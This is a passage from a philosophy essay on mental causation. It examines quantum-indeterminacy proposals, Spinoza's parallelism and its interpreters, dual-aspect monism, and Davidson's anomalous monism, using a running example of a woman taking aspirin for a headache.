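According to standard quantum mechanics, physical causes determine only the probability of some events. Masi's example is a nucleus of bismuth-212, which has an even chance of decaying within about an hour, with no hidden cause that determines when. If some events in the brain are like this, perhaps experience can influence them without overriding any physical cause.

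Suppose that, according to physics, a nerve cell has a 0.50 chance of releasing its signal, given everything physical about the cell and its surroundings, but that pain raises the chance to 0.51. Researchers could detect the change by counting releases. In 19,600 trials they would expect 9,800 releases if pain had no influence, and random variation would typically move the count by about 70 in either direction. If they reported an influence only when the count differed from 9,800 by more than 137, they would wrongly report one in about 5 per cent of experiments where pain had no influence. If pain did raise the chance to 0.51, the expected count would be 9,996, and they would detect the influence in about 80 per cent of experiments. Detecting an increase from 0.50 to only 0.501 as reliably would take about a hundred times as many trials.

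No one could run this experiment on the woman's brain at present, because her brain is never in exactly the same state twice. The researchers would have to calculate the chance from physics and compare it with what happened while she was in pain. Comparing her brain with and without a headache would not be enough, because the neural activity differs between the two conditions and the chances might therefore differ for purely physical reasons.

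The example also shows why quantum indeterminacy does not avoid the exclusion argument. Probabilistic closure requires the physical circumstances to fix the chance of a release. If those circumstances alone would make it 0.50 and pain raises it to 0.51, they did not fix it. An experience that changes the odds therefore conflicts with physics just as much as one that pushes a particle off course. If the experience leaves the chance at 0.50, there is no such conflict, but defenders of mental causation still have to explain what difference the experience makes.

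Masi proposes that a mind could choose the order in which quantum events occur without changing their overall frequencies. He illustrates this with a hundred steps of random length and direction. Someone who takes the same steps in a different order follows a different path but ends up in the same place. Because the frequencies stay the same, he argues, no physical law needs to change.

But physics assigns a chance to each event as well as to the total. If a cell has twenty independent opportunities to release its signal, each with a probability of 0.50, and releases it ten times, those releases could come in 184,756 different orders, all equally likely. If pain regularly made the releases come early, so that the hand moved sooner, the total would still be ten, but early releases would be far more common than expected from those probabilities. If pain favoured no order over any other, it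 would not help to explain why the hand moved. A single choice might leave no statistical trace, because any one sequence is consistent with the odds. But people regularly take painkillers when they are in pain, and if pain produces this pattern by arranging quantum events, the arrangement should show up in the statistics of those events.

### The dual-aspect monist's options

A dual-aspect monist could accept causal closure and count the whole headache as the sufficient physical cause, but would still have to explain how its hurting is causally relevant.

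Rejecting closure allows the painfulness of a headache to affect what the hand does, but it also implies that somewhere between the headache and the hand, a cell must behave in a way that physicists could not predict from the forces they find elsewhere. This behaviour could still be regular. If a certain pattern of firing always has a painful side, the unexpected behaviour would always follow that pattern, and physiologists might describe it as a new law that applies only to brains. Such a law would resemble the mental forces of the early Newtonians, but without a separate soul. The hypothesis is respectable, but researchers have found no sign of such a law in a century of studying nerve cells.

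Benovsky accepts that closure "has to be abandoned", because on his view nothing in the world is simply physical. Everything is "phental", or of a nature unknown to us. But he calls the loss harmless. He argues that the important idea in closure is that causes and effects are of the same kind, the kind that the world is made of. He can keep this idea if the headache and the hand's movement are both phental.

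Benovsky may be giving up more than he has to. On Papineau's definition, a cause counts as physical if we can identify it without using mental terms, even if it also has a mental side. He could therefore accept closure for whole events.

Benovsky's replacement principle rules out Descartes's souls, which differ in kind from the bodies they are supposed to move, and so it answers Elisabeth's objection. But it does not require physical causes to be enough. Suppose the headache exerted a special force on the woman's nerve cells, one that no physicist could derive from the known forces. The headache and the cells would both be phental, so the principle would hold, but closure would fail. The principle would also hold if only the neural side of the headache moved her hand and the hurting had no effect. It therefore does not settle whether the pain moves her hand, which is what the exclusion argument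 is about.

To that extent, Benovsky answers a different question. A brick and the window it breaks are both coloured, solid objects, but belonging to the same kind does not make the brick's colour relevant to the damage. His change of vocabulary also doesn't affect the evidence for closure, because physiologists who trace a signal from the brain to the arm find the same sequence whether they call the nerve cells physical or phental. A critic can therefore accept all of Benovsky's claims about kinds and still apply the exclusion argument to the two aspects of the headache, unless Benovsky can show that an event with two aspects does not act in virtue of one of them.

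## Giving each aspect its own chain of causes

Spinoza holds that the pain and the brain activity do not compete to move the hand, because mental causes have only mental effects and physical causes have only physical ones. The woman's headache causes her decision to take an aspirin, and her brain state causes her hand to move. The two chains match step for step, but neither acts on the other. Philosophers call this doctrine parallelism.

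Spinoza argued for this in the *Ethics* (1677), which he set out like a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. Scholars cite these by part and number, so 1a4 is the fourth axiom of Part 1 and 2p7 is the seventh proposition of Part 2. The scholium, or explanatory note, attached to that proposition is 2p7s.

### One substance, two attributes

Spinoza defines a substance as something that exists in itself and that we can conceive without the concept of anything else. An attribute is what the intellect perceives as making up a substance's essence. Human beings know two attributes: thought, which covers everything mental, and extension, which means taking up space. A mode is a modification of a substance. It exists in something else, and we have to conceive it through that other thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy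 of Mind* (2022) gives the example of a wrinkle in a rug, which is one way the rug can be. Spinoza thinks there is only one substance, which he calls God or Nature. Pebbles, people and headaches are all modes of it.

Descartes argued that thought and extension must belong to different substances, because we can clearly conceive either without the other. Spinoza agrees in 1p10 that we conceive each attribute through itself, but he adds in the note that it doesn't follow that there are two substances. On his view, neither attribute reduces to the other, but one substance can have both. Van Cleve, in *Two Problems in Spinoza's Theory of Mind*, calls this position a "dualism of compatibles", a term he borrows from C. D. Broad.

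### Why no cause crosses over

Spinoza's case against interaction has four steps.

1. We conceive each attribute through itself (1p10), so the concept of thought does not depend on the concept of extension, or the reverse.
2. The concept of a mode involves the concept of its own attribute and of no other. Spinoza states this in the proof of 2p6.
3. Knowledge of an effect depends on and involves knowledge of its cause (1a4).
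4. If a brain state caused a pain, then by step 3 conceiving the pain would involve conceiving something extended, which step 2 rules out. The same reasoning prevents a pain from causing a movement.

In 3p2 he applies the result to people, arguing that the body cannot make the mind think and the mind cannot make the body move or rest. He adds in the scholium that no one knows how the mind moves the body or how much motion it can produce. He concludes that people who trace an action to the mind are "using words without meaning" or hiding their ignorance of its cause. This position goes beyond the closure principle in the exclusion argument, because Spinoza accepts strong closure and adds its mental counterpart, that no mental event has a non-mental cause.

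Van Cleve does not see how the argument's second step follows from the first. Even if the concept of thought in general does not require the concept of extension, some particular thoughts might. The woman's wish to swallow a tablet, for instance, is hard to describe without mentioning a tablet. Spinoza could reply that a wish can be about a body without being a way of taking up space, but he would still have to show that thoughts never involve extension in any other way.

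In *Spinoza's EIp10 As a Solution to a Paradox about Rules*, Rauschenbach (2020) also finds the first step weak. Spinoza derives 1p10 from his definitions: an attribute makes up the essence of a substance, and we conceive a substance through itself, so we must conceive the attribute the same way. Rauschenbach asks why a requirement on substances should apply to each of their attributes. A follower of Descartes, who used the same terms, would have no reason to accept that it does.

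### Why the two chains match

According to 2p7, ideas have the same "order and connection" as things. Spinoza uses "idea" for the mental counterpart of a thing, and he thinks every physical thing has one. In *Spinoza's Metaphysics*, Jonathan Bennett (1996) states the claim more exactly. Mental and bodily items are paired, and one mental item causes another if and only if the bodily counterpart of the first causes the bodily counterpart of the second.

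In his one-line official proof of parallelism, Spinoza argues that because knowledge of an effect depends on knowledge of its cause (1a4), the ideas of things must follow one another in the same order as the things themselves. Jonathan Bennett thinks this is far too little to prove parallelism and looks for a better reason in the scholium. There Spinoza identifies each physical mode with its mental counterpart, calling the pair "one and the same thing, but expressed in two ways". His example is a circle existing in nature and the idea of that circle.

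If the paired items are identical, their identity explains why the chains match. Van Cleve lists two other explanations: Leibniz's view that God arranged the match, and Descartes's view that causal laws link the mental to the physical. Spinoza rejects both and relies on identity, which makes him a dual-aspect monist about events as well as substance.

For the aspirin, the two chains might run as follows.

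| Stage | Physical chain | Mental chain |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Nerves in her head send signals to the brain | Ideas of those signals, which she does not notice |
| Headache | A pattern of brain activity | The pain |
| Choice | A later pattern of brain activity | The decision to take an aspirin |
| Action | Her arm muscles contract and her hand closes on the tablet | An idea of that movement, part of which she feels |
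| Relief | The drug acts and the first pattern fades | Ideas of the drug acting, then relief |

For Spinoza, mental events cause only mental events, and physical events cause only physical events. The woman believes that she took the aspirin because her head hurt. Spinoza can accept this if she means that the pain led her to decide to take it, but he thinks she is mistaken if she means that the pain moved her hand. His view differs from Huxley's epiphenomenalism because it allows the pain to have mental effects, such as her decision.

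Spinoza knew that experience seems to count against his view, since people feel that they speak or stay silent because the mind decides. He answers that they are conscious of their actions but ignorant of the causes. Jonathan Bennett offers a fuller explanation, using the example of a stab followed by a pain and a cry. On his account, the stab causes the bodily counterpart of the pain, and that counterpart causes the cry. In the mental chain, the pain comes from the idea of the stab and leads in turn to an idea of the cry. We notice the stab and the cry from the physical chain and the pain from the mental one, and we mistakenly conclude that the stab caused the pain and the pain caused the cry.

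Noorloos (2022), in *Mind-Body Parallelism and Spinoza's Philosophy of Mind*, objects that this explains why mind and body seem to interact but gives no reason to deny that they do. Spinoza's own claim that the pain and the brain state are identical seems to imply that they interact.

### If the headache is the brain state

The difficulty takes three lines to state.

1. The woman's brain state causes her hand to move.
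2. Her headache is identical to her brain state.
3. Therefore, her headache causes her hand to move.

Identity physicalists use this argument to defend mental causation against the exclusion problem. Spinoza accepts both premises but denies the conclusion, which seems to violate Leibniz's Law, the principle that if two things are identical, every property of one is a property of the other. Causing the hand to move seems to be a property of the brain state, so the headache should have it too.

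Michael Della Rocca defends Spinoza by denying that the conclusion follows. He proposes that for Spinoza "causes" creates what philosophers call an opaque context, as "believes" does, so whether a statement is true depends on how it picks out the thing it is about. In Noorloos's example, someone may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although they were the same man. Similarly, the event causes the movement when we conceive it as a brain state but not when we conceive it as a headache. Della Rocca's main evidence is 2p6, where Spinoza says that God causes the modes of an attribute only "in so far as he is considered through" that attribute.

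This reading fits the text well, but it makes many other predicates opaque. Spinoza holds that whatever is extended has the extended substance as its cause. Calling something extended therefore implies a causal claim about it, so "is extended" becomes opaque too, as does any predicate that implies extension, such as being in a particular place. Van Cleve points out that alibis would then fail. If the robber was in the bank at noon on Monday and the suspect was across town, we conclude that the suspect is not the robber, because otherwise both would have been in the same place. This reasoning is invalid if "was in the bank" is opaque. Van Cleve considers allowing exceptions only for identities between something mental and something physical, but thinks that this would take considerable work to develop.

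Noorloos reports another objection, from Olli Koistinen. If causal claims hold only relative to how we conceive events, we cannot ask what caused the hand to move independently of how we conceive that movement. Davidson avoided this result by reading 3p2 of the *Ethics* as denying only that mental events explain physical ones, but Noorloos finds little sign in the book that Spinoza separated causing from explaining.

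Van Cleve would rather keep Leibniz's Law and revise the causal claims. On this revision, nothing ever simply causes anything, and events have effects only "qua" (as) mental or "qua" physical. The headache qua physical moves the hand, and the brain state, which is the same event, qua mental produces the decision. Spinoza can accept both statements without adding that the headache qua mental moves the hand. He can do so even if the event's two aspects necessarily go together, just as a machine can respond to a triangle's corners and ignore its sides. Van Cleve is not satisfied with this solution, because it is unclear what "the headache qua mental" refers to. He also wonders how much of the ban on interaction is left.

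Much of the ban remains, though not the part that concerned Elisabeth. On this version, the efficacy and relevance questions have separate answers. The headache, as a whole event, does move the woman's hand, but only in virtue of its physical aspect. It produces her decision in virtue of hurting. The exclusion argument does not threaten this position, because Spinoza already accepts its conclusion. The drawback is that the hurting makes no difference to where her hand goes, and most people want mental causation to include that difference.

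### Jonathan Bennett's shared feature

Jonathan Bennett interprets the identity differently in an earlier paper, *Spinoza's Mode-identity Thesis* (1981). On his reading, the brain state consists in the world's being extended and having some complex feature F, and the headache consists in the world's being thinking and having the same feature F. He compares F to the feature that makes a female a sister and a male a brother. The single "mode" in 2p7s is F, without either attribute. Since the one substance is both thinking and extended, F always occurs with both attributes, which is why the chains match.

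The original argument no longer works, because the headache and the brain state share F but are different combinations. But F allows a new inference. If the world is thinking and F, and it is also extended, then it is extended and F. Anyone who could reason this way could work out the woman's brain state from her pain. Jonathan Bennett's solution is that no intellect, not even an unlimited one, can think of F apart from an attribute. He also takes Spinoza's causal connections to be ones that somebody could follow in thought. This fits the end of 2p7s, where Spinoza explains the separation of the two chains in terms of how we must "explain" and "consider" things. On this reading, the pain and the brain state are not causally connected, because nobody can use F to infer one from the other.

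It is hard to accept that causation depends on what an intellect can follow, because if F is really present on both sides, it seems to connect them whether or not anyone can think about it. Nobody can give an example of such a feature, either. Jonathan Bennett observes that we cannot say what must be added to being coloured to get red, so some features cannot be separated out. But nobody can show that the feature that distinguishes red from other colours also applies to things without colour. One could invent a feature that belongs to all red things and all even numbers, but it would not mark a real similarity between them. Bennett is pessimistic about finding a version of the thesis that is both true and non-trivial, and says that he is explaining Spinoza rather than defending him.

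Jonathan Bennett's reading also conflicts with Spinoza's usual practice. In the proof of 2p6, modes involve the concept of their attribute, so Bennett has to suppose that the word "mode" changes its meaning in 2p7. His reading makes F more basic than thought or extension, which brings Spinoza closer to theories that put a neutral layer beneath both aspects, such as the one Wolfgang Pauli and Carl Jung proposed in the twentieth century.

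### Must a cause share concepts with its effect?

All these readings are meant to preserve the ban on interaction, which depends on the premise that a cause must be conceptually connected to its effect. Descartes agreed that the concepts of thought and extension are independent, but still believed that minds and bodies act on each other. Spinoza needs the premise to rule this out.

Jonathan Bennett explains that Spinoza recognised only one kind of necessary connection, which joined causes to effects just as it joined premises to conclusions. The physics of impact, which Leibniz also accepted, gave Spinoza some reason to believe this. If two bodies cannot occupy the same place and one moves into the other's place, the other has to move. Anyone who understands what a body is can see why. No such reasoning explains why bodies should attract each other. Leibniz called attraction miraculous, but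 Newton's theory of gravity succeeded anyway.

David Hume objected in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that no causal connection works as Spinoza supposed. We can always conceive of a cause without its usual effect, and we learn what causes what by observing which events regularly go together. No one could discover that aspirin relieves headaches by examining the concept of aspirin. Hume applied the point to mind and body. Thought and motion are very different, but experience shows them constantly joined, and we have no better evidence for causation between bodies.

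Defenders of Spinoza could weaken the axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Wilson takes Spinoza's claim that knowledge of an effect "involves" knowledge of its cause to mean only that we cannot conceive a particular body without extension or a particular mind without thought. This weaker axiom is easy to accept, but by itself it does not rule out a brain state causing a pain.

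Rauschenbach finds a stronger defence in Spinoza's early work, the *Short Treatise on God, Man, and His Well-Being*. There Spinoza sometimes allows the soul to redirect the "spirits", the fine matter thought to flow through the nerves. As an objection to his own view, he asks why a soul that can redirect the spirits, although it has nothing in common with them, cannot also set a resting body in motion or move any body it likes. He wants to say that Paul's soul can move Paul's body but not Peter's.

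Rauschenbach turns this into an argument against interaction. Suppose that thought and extension are conceptually independent but souls still move bodies. Nothing in the concept of Paul's soul would then connect it with one body rather than another, so we would have grounds to doubt that Paul's soul cannot move Peter's body. But we have no such grounds. Since both sides accept that the concepts are independent, we should give up interaction. Positing a law that ties each soul to its own body does not help because, as Leibniz noted, some rule fits any pattern, however irregular. The argument resembles the problem of pairing souls with bodies, but it concerns what we are entitled to believe about the pairing. Rauschenbach admits to having no biographical evidence that this reasoning led Spinoza to the position of the *Ethics*.

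Hume's followers can reply that the woman has often decided to move her own hand and seen it move, and that no decision of hers has ever moved her neighbour's. This is good evidence about which body her decisions affect, just as trials with magnets are good evidence that they attract iron and not wood. Rauschenbach holds that conceptual independence leaves believers in interaction with no justification at all, not merely without certainty. That is true only if nothing but conceptual connections can justify causal claims, which Hume denied. The sceptical argument may trouble someone who shares Descartes's standards of certainty, but it does not independently establish the premise.

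A dual-aspect monist could drop the premise and adopt parallelism as a hypothesis. Noorloos recommends parallelism to present-day philosophers in roughly this way, as a claim about explanation that dualists, physicalists and neutral monists could all accept. But then both chains need evidence. Physiologists can trace long stretches of the physical chain without mentioning minds, but nobody has traced a comparable stretch of the mental chain without mentioning bodies.

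### What the mental chain has to contain

Light from the aspirin bottle reaches the woman's eyes and appears to cause her to see it. Spinoza cannot let the light cause her experience, so he needs a mental cause. He can use the idea of the bottle, which exists in the intellect of God or Nature, because her mind is part of that intellect. The bottle acts on her eyes and brain, and in parallel the idea of the bottle causes her to see it. This account is consistent, but it requires the bottle to have a mental side. Spinoza accepts that consequence in the scholium to 2p13, where he writes that all things are "animated" in different degrees.

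In the same scholium, he may break his own rule when he writes that we must know the nature of the human body to determine how the human mind differs from others. This looks like explaining something mental by something physical. He could reply that we can learn about a mind by studying the body that matches it, even if the body causes nothing in the mind. It is less clear that this reply covers his further claim that the human mind just is the idea of a particular body, since that seems to make the body part of what the mind is.

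Dreamless sleep presents a harder problem. Suppose the woman takes the tablet, falls into a dreamless sleep and wakes without a headache. The physical chain is unbroken, because the drug was working in her body throughout. Her relief also needs a mental cause, but she remembers feeling nothing for hours. According to 2p12, however, her mind perceives everything that happens in her body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to make that claim less implausible. Her perceptions of the drug might be so confused that she cannot tell them apart or notice them. Or the claim might cover only changes that affect how her body works as a whole, in which case she would not have to perceive every event in her pancreas. Spinoza also writes of minds that are conscious of almost nothing, such as an infant's, and many interpreters take him to hold that consciousness comes in degrees.

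These replies complete the mental chain by giving the woman's relief mental causes that nobody feels, and the only reason to believe in those causes is that the theory requires them. Leaving the gap open would be worse for a parallelist, because her relief would then have either a physical cause, which parallelism forbids, or no cause at all. Jonathan Bennett thinks Spinoza would have rejected gaps anyway, because Spinoza believed that everything has an explanation and could see none for why only some physical items should have mental partners.

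Finally, thought seems to contain more than extension does. Spinoza defines God as having infinite attributes, and in 2p3 he holds that God has an idea of everything that follows from God's essence. If there are attributes besides thought and extension, thought must also include ideas of their modes, and those ideas have no bodily counterparts. Jonathan Bennett replies that "infinite attributes" may mean only "all the attributes", of which there could be just two. He concedes that Spinoza's late letters count against this reading, since Spinoza tries in them to explain why we know of no other attributes. A modern dual-aspect monist can avoid the problem by positing only two aspects.

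Ideas about ideas are a problem for parallelism even with only two aspects. The woman can have a pain and also be aware of having it. In Spinoza's system every idea has a further idea of it, without end, but there is only one brain state to match them all. He answers that the idea of an idea is the same idea, considered as an act of thinking and apart from its object. But people can have a headache for an hour before they notice it, and they look for aspirin only after they notice it. If noticing the pain leads to a decision that the pain alone did not produce, the noticing is a further link in the mental chain, and a parallelist has to find a further brain state to match it.

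## Treating the whole event as the cause

Parallelists need a complete chain of mental causes, including some that nobody feels. A dual-aspect monist can avoid this by holding that there is only one causal chain, made up of whole events. The woman's headache is a single event that hurts and also consists of firing neurons, and it causes her hand to close on the tablet. The hurting and the neurons do not act on each other.

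Benovsky reaches this position by asking what made mental causation a problem. He distinguishes three objections to dualism: dualists cannot explain how one realm acts on another, they give each action two causes where one would do, and they have to abandon closure. He traces all three to the belief in two realms, so he thinks dualists can weaken the objections but never remove them. If the world contains only things that are both physical and mental, nothing has to act across realms, and the hand's movement has no second cause.

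The relevance question remains. Benovsky comes closest to addressing it when he criticises nonreductive physicalists, who make the mental depend on the physical but not the other way round. He thinks this one-way dependence makes the mental look like a by-product that causes nothing. He gives the two aspects equal standing, but that does not guarantee either of them a role in any particular effect. When a brick breaks a window, its mass matters and its redness does not. Whether the hurting is more like the mass or the redness depends partly on what an aspect is.

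### What an aspect is

On the most familiar account, an aspect is a property. Hashemi (2024), in *A Panpsychist Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, cites Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) for the view that a thing's mental and physical aspects are two fundamental properties, neither reducible to the other. In *How to Understand Russellian Panpsychism*, Hashemi (2024) finds Nagel's position closer to neutral monism in 2002 and to panpsychism in 2012.

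If the hurting is a property, it is at least the sort of feature that could matter to what the headache does. Le Bihan argues that this leads nowhere, because there is no good place to locate the causing:

- If the thing that has the properties does the causing, neither its mental nor its physical properties do any work.
- If only its physical properties do, the hurting is idle.
- If only its mental properties do, ordinary physical causation disappears.
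- If both do, overdetermination returns.

He finds that it makes no difference whether the mental and physical properties belong to a neutral property or directly to the thing. He concludes that aspects form a basic category of their own, distinct from properties, and that nothing further explains them.

Benovsky also denies that aspects are properties. On the realist version of his view, having two sides is part of the headache's nature. He compares this to a photon, which behaves like a particle in some experiments and like a wave in others. On one common interpretation, a photon is a "wavicle", both particle and wave, rather than a particle that sometimes takes on wave-like properties. On the anti-realist version, which he prefers, nobody knows what the headache is in itself, and the hurting and the neural firing are two ways it appears to us.

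The photon makes a dual nature easier to accept, but it is a poor model for the causal role of pain. When physicists send photons one at a time through two slits, each photon arrives at a single spot, and the spots gradually build up into bands. The particle-like side accounts for the spots and the wave-like side for the bands, so each explains something that the other does not. But physiologists have found nothing about the movement of the woman's hand that the physical side leaves for the hurting to explain.

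The anti-realist reading has a different difficulty. If the hurting is an appearance, it must appear to someone, and its appearing is itself something that happens. The woman reaches for the aspirin because of how the headache appears to her. The question is still whether this appearing affects her hand, and saying that something unknown lies behind it does not answer that.

Hashemi accepts that aspects are real but tries to avoid treating them as additional things that exist. He defines an aspect of a thing as a way of genuinely conceiving and accurately describing its essence, which is what it is to be that thing. Following E. J. Lowe, he argues that an essence cannot be a further thing, since that thing would need an essence of its own, and so on without end. A true conception of an essence therefore adds no further thing to the world either. We don't simply make aspects up, because an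 object's essence determines which conceptions of it are true.

Hashemi illustrates this with the duck-rabbit, a drawing associated with Joseph Jastrow and Ludwig Wittgenstein that one can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The same drawing makes both descriptions true, and neither is complete. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Someone who sees the rabbit has the whole drawing in view and can work out where the duck is, but nobody could work out how a headache feels from a neural description alone. He says a conceptual barrier separates the mental and physical aspects.

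The comparison also fails in a way that matters more for causation. The duck-rabbit has a third description, as lines on paper, which determines where the duck's bill and the rabbit's ears are. Any effect the drawing has on a photocopier or a viewer is due to those lines. Hashemi offers no corresponding description of the headache. If there were one, it would be neither mental nor physical, and his theory would become a form of neutral monism, which he rejects.

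### Aspects that cannot come apart

Hashemi uses his definition to answer Howell's objection to Russellian panpsychists. Howell describes possible worlds that match ours physically but contain different experiences or none, and concludes from them that our experiences make no difference to what happens. Hashemi replies that Howell has assumed two separable properties. His argument, applied to the headache, runs as follows.

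1. To show in Howell's way that the hurting is idle, someone must describe a possible event that is just like the headache and has the same effects, but does not hurt.
2. The headache has a single kind of property, with a mental and a physical aspect.
3. Aspects are inseparable from the property that has them, so nothing could have this property without both.
4. Therefore, no event could be just like the headache except for the hurting, and Howell's objection fails.

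Hashemi does not want this answer to depend on any particular view of causation or the laws of nature, so he sets out three versions of his theory.

- Strong: the same properties have the same effects in every possible world. A headache exactly like the woman's, in the same circumstances, would have to move her hand.
- Moderate: the same properties could have had different effects. If the laws had been different, the same headache might have left her hand still.
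- Weak: dual-aspect properties do all the causing in the actual world, but other possible worlds contain radically different properties. Some of those worlds are wholly physical, and others are wholly mental.

On all three versions, nobody could take the hurting away from her headache and leave the rest in place. Howell asked whether the same physical facts could go with different experiences. The moderate version does not allow this, because it keeps the tie between the two aspects fixed. It does say that the same causes could have different effects.

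The weak version does not rule out Howell's worry. Suppose that one of the wholly physical worlds contains a woman whose neurons fire in the same pattern and whose hand closes on a tablet, but who feels nothing. Her brain event lacks the dual-aspect property, so the third step of the argument still holds. Yet a physiologist would describe the two events identically, and the hand moves in both cases. Hashemi says that such worlds are radically different from ours. To exclude this one, he would have to add that no wholly physical world could match ours in everything that physicists describe, and the inseparability of aspects does not imply that.

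Another difficulty is explaining why the mental and physical aspects are inseparable. Le Bihan openly describes aspects as "problem-solvers", which philosophers introduce to guarantee that the mental and the physical go together. Defining "aspect" so that a thing's aspects are inseparable does not establish that pain and neural firing are aspects in that sense. Benovsky complains that nonreductive physicalists merely stipulate that the mental depends on the physical, without explaining how. A physicalist could make the same complaint about aspects that are inseparable by definition.

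Even if the hurting and the physical aspect of the event were inseparable, that would not settle whether the hurting helps to cause anything. A triangle's sides and corners are inseparable too, yet a machine that counts corners responds only to the corners. Hashemi's argument removes one way of showing that the hurting has no effect, but its defenders still need a reason to think that it has one.

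He does better at explaining why a world physically like ours but without experience seems possible, which anyone who accepts a necessary tie has to explain. The two conceptions of the headache are distinct, so a person can think of it in neural terms and leave out the hurting without making a mistake in reasoning. Similarly, someone can think of the drawing as just a rabbit, although it could never be just a rabbit. But identity physicalists can explain why such a world seems possible in much the same way, since they also hold that we have two ways of thinking about one thing.

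### Davidson's anomalous monism

Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for treating whole events as the causes. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), begins with three principles:

- Causal interaction: at least some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them.
- The nomological character of causality: whenever one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law, meaning one without exceptions.
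- The anomalism of the mental: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The principles seem to conflict. If the woman's decision to take an aspirin causes her hand to move, a strict law must cover both events, yet there are no strict laws about decisions. Davidson replies that causation relates events "no matter how described", whereas laws are linguistic and apply to events only under certain descriptions. The law can therefore cover her decision under some other description. He thinks that only physics could supply strict laws, so the decision must have a physical description and therefore be a physical event. He thus identifies mental events with physical ones without relying on any law that links kinds of thought to kinds of brain activity. His argument requires that there be no strict law of that sort.

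He supports the third principle by arguing that when we attribute thoughts to people, we look for beliefs and desires that make them as rational as possible, whereas physicists follow no such rule when they describe particles. A belief or desire also leads to action only together with other beliefs and desires. The woman's wish for relief will lead her to the aspirin only if she believes the bottle contains aspirin, does not believe she has just taken some, and so on without limit.

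This reasoning suits a decision better than a pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, the theory concerns beliefs, desires and other thoughts with content, and does not address pains or tickles. Davidson counts an event as mental if a description containing a verb such as "believes" or "notices" picks it out, and he wondered whether pains would qualify. The test is so broad that it counts a collision between two distant stars as mental, because one can describe it as the collision that happened when Jones noticed a pencil rolling across his desk. This did not trouble Davidson, since counting more events as mental only strengthened his claim that all mental events are physical. A dual-aspect monist cannot apply his argument about rationality to the headache, but can still adopt his view that events have the same effects however they are described.

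Kim, Ernest Sosa and others objected that anomalous monism makes mental properties causally irrelevant. If the strict laws involve only physical properties, a decision seems to move a hand only in virtue of its physical properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Properties and Causal Relevance* presents Ted Honderich's early form of the objection. When someone puts a green fruit on a scale, its weight moves the pointer and its colour does not. Honderich says this is because a strict law links the weight, but not the colour, to the reading. By this standard, the fact that an event is a decision is as irrelevant to the hand's movement as the fruit's colour is to the pointer's.

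The encyclopedia gives two replies to Honderich. The first is that whether a feature is relevant depends on the effect in question. A fruit's colour may be irrelevant to the pointer's movement and still catch a customer's eye. The second is that a condition can be necessary for an effect without being responsible for it. Nobody can talk without having been born, but birth does not explain why someone can talk. So even if every cause must have physical properties that fall under a strict law, those properties alone may not account for what it does. These replies block Honderich's inference, but they do not show that mental properties have a causal role. The fruit's colour catches the eye because its skin reflects some wavelengths of light and absorbs others, which a physicist can also describe.

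Davidson's own reply rests on his claim that how we describe events makes no difference to what causes what. *The Properties of Singular Causation* quotes his example of the American invasion of Panama, whose consequences were the same whether or not anyone called it "Operation Just Cause".

Encyclopedia.com's *Mental Causation* gives a good reason to doubt that Davidson can simply call the whole event the cause. If one apple weighs less than another, it does so however anyone describes them, but it does so because of their weights. Causation may work in the same way. Davidson would then be right that descriptions do not change effects, but his critics could still ask which features of the event produced them. To avoid the question, he has to deny that events have mental and physical properties in the sense his critics intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him in a nominalist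 tradition that does deny this, but a dual-aspect monist who believes the aspects are real cannot.

Davidson also tried to answer the critics on their own terms. He held that two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically, a relation called supervenience. If the woman had decided to leave the bottle alone, her brain would have been in a different state, and her hand would not have moved. Davidson concluded that mental properties do make a difference to what events cause. The entry on anomalous monism objects that he has the dependence backwards, because philosophers normally appeal to supervenience to say that physical differences account for mental ones.

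Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer defended Davidson with a similar appeal to what would have happened if the event had not been a decision to take an aspirin. An opponent can reply that the fair test is to remove the decision's mental property and keep its physical ones. The hand would still have moved, so the physical properties alone appear to account for the movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, LePore and Loewer answer that the test works equally well in reverse. The hand would also have moved if the event had been the same decision with different physical properties, yet nobody infers that the neurons are irrelevant. Louise Antony denies this symmetry because, in her view, if mental properties are as lawless as Davidson says, we cannot know what a decision without its physical properties would have caused.

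If aspects are inseparable, as Hashemi holds, neither test is possible, because both describe events that could not occur. The hurting therefore fails neither test, but this is not evidence that it moved her hand.

### Whether aspects cause anything

Hashemi writes that "neither the physical aspect nor the mental aspect causes anything", because only the property that has the aspects is a cause. He also says that both aspects "play a causally efficacious role". At face value, the two statements contradict each other.

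They are consistent if "efficacious" is read loosely, so that an aspect counts as efficacious merely because it belongs to something that causes the effect. But on that reading, the greenness of the fruit is efficacious in moving the pointer, and the hurting could be efficacious without making any difference.

Hashemi may instead have explanation in mind, since he says we understand what a property causes by describing its aspects. This resembles Davidson's distinction between causing and explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the collapse, but saying so does not explain the collapse. Similarly, "her head hurt" explains why the woman took an aspirin much better than "the event she later mentioned to her sister" does, because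 it makes her action intelligible. But an epiphenomenalist can agree that people find this explanation satisfying and still hold that it refers to something that only accompanies the real cause.

A third reading is more promising, and relies on the difference between being a cause and being causally relevant. Hashemi could say that the whole headache is the only cause, and that it acts in virtue of its essence. Since that essence is both mental and physical, both aspects would be causally relevant to the effect, and his two statements would be compatible.

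He would still need a reason to think that the headache acts in virtue of its whole essence. By his own account, the neural description is accurate but partial, so the essence includes something that the description leaves out, and the movement of the hand may not depend on that part. The strong version of his theory gives some support to the idea that it does, because on that version what a property is determines its effects. The moderate version gives less support. If the same headache could have left the hand still under other laws, its effects depend partly on the laws, and the laws that physicists have found involve only physical quantities.

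Hashemi says physicists have not discovered mental causes because they investigate the world only through its physical aspect. This would explain why a physiologist's report does not mention pain, but not why the report seems complete without it.

### Real differences or two descriptions

The two aspects are either really different features of the headache or two descriptions of the same facts, and each option has a drawback.

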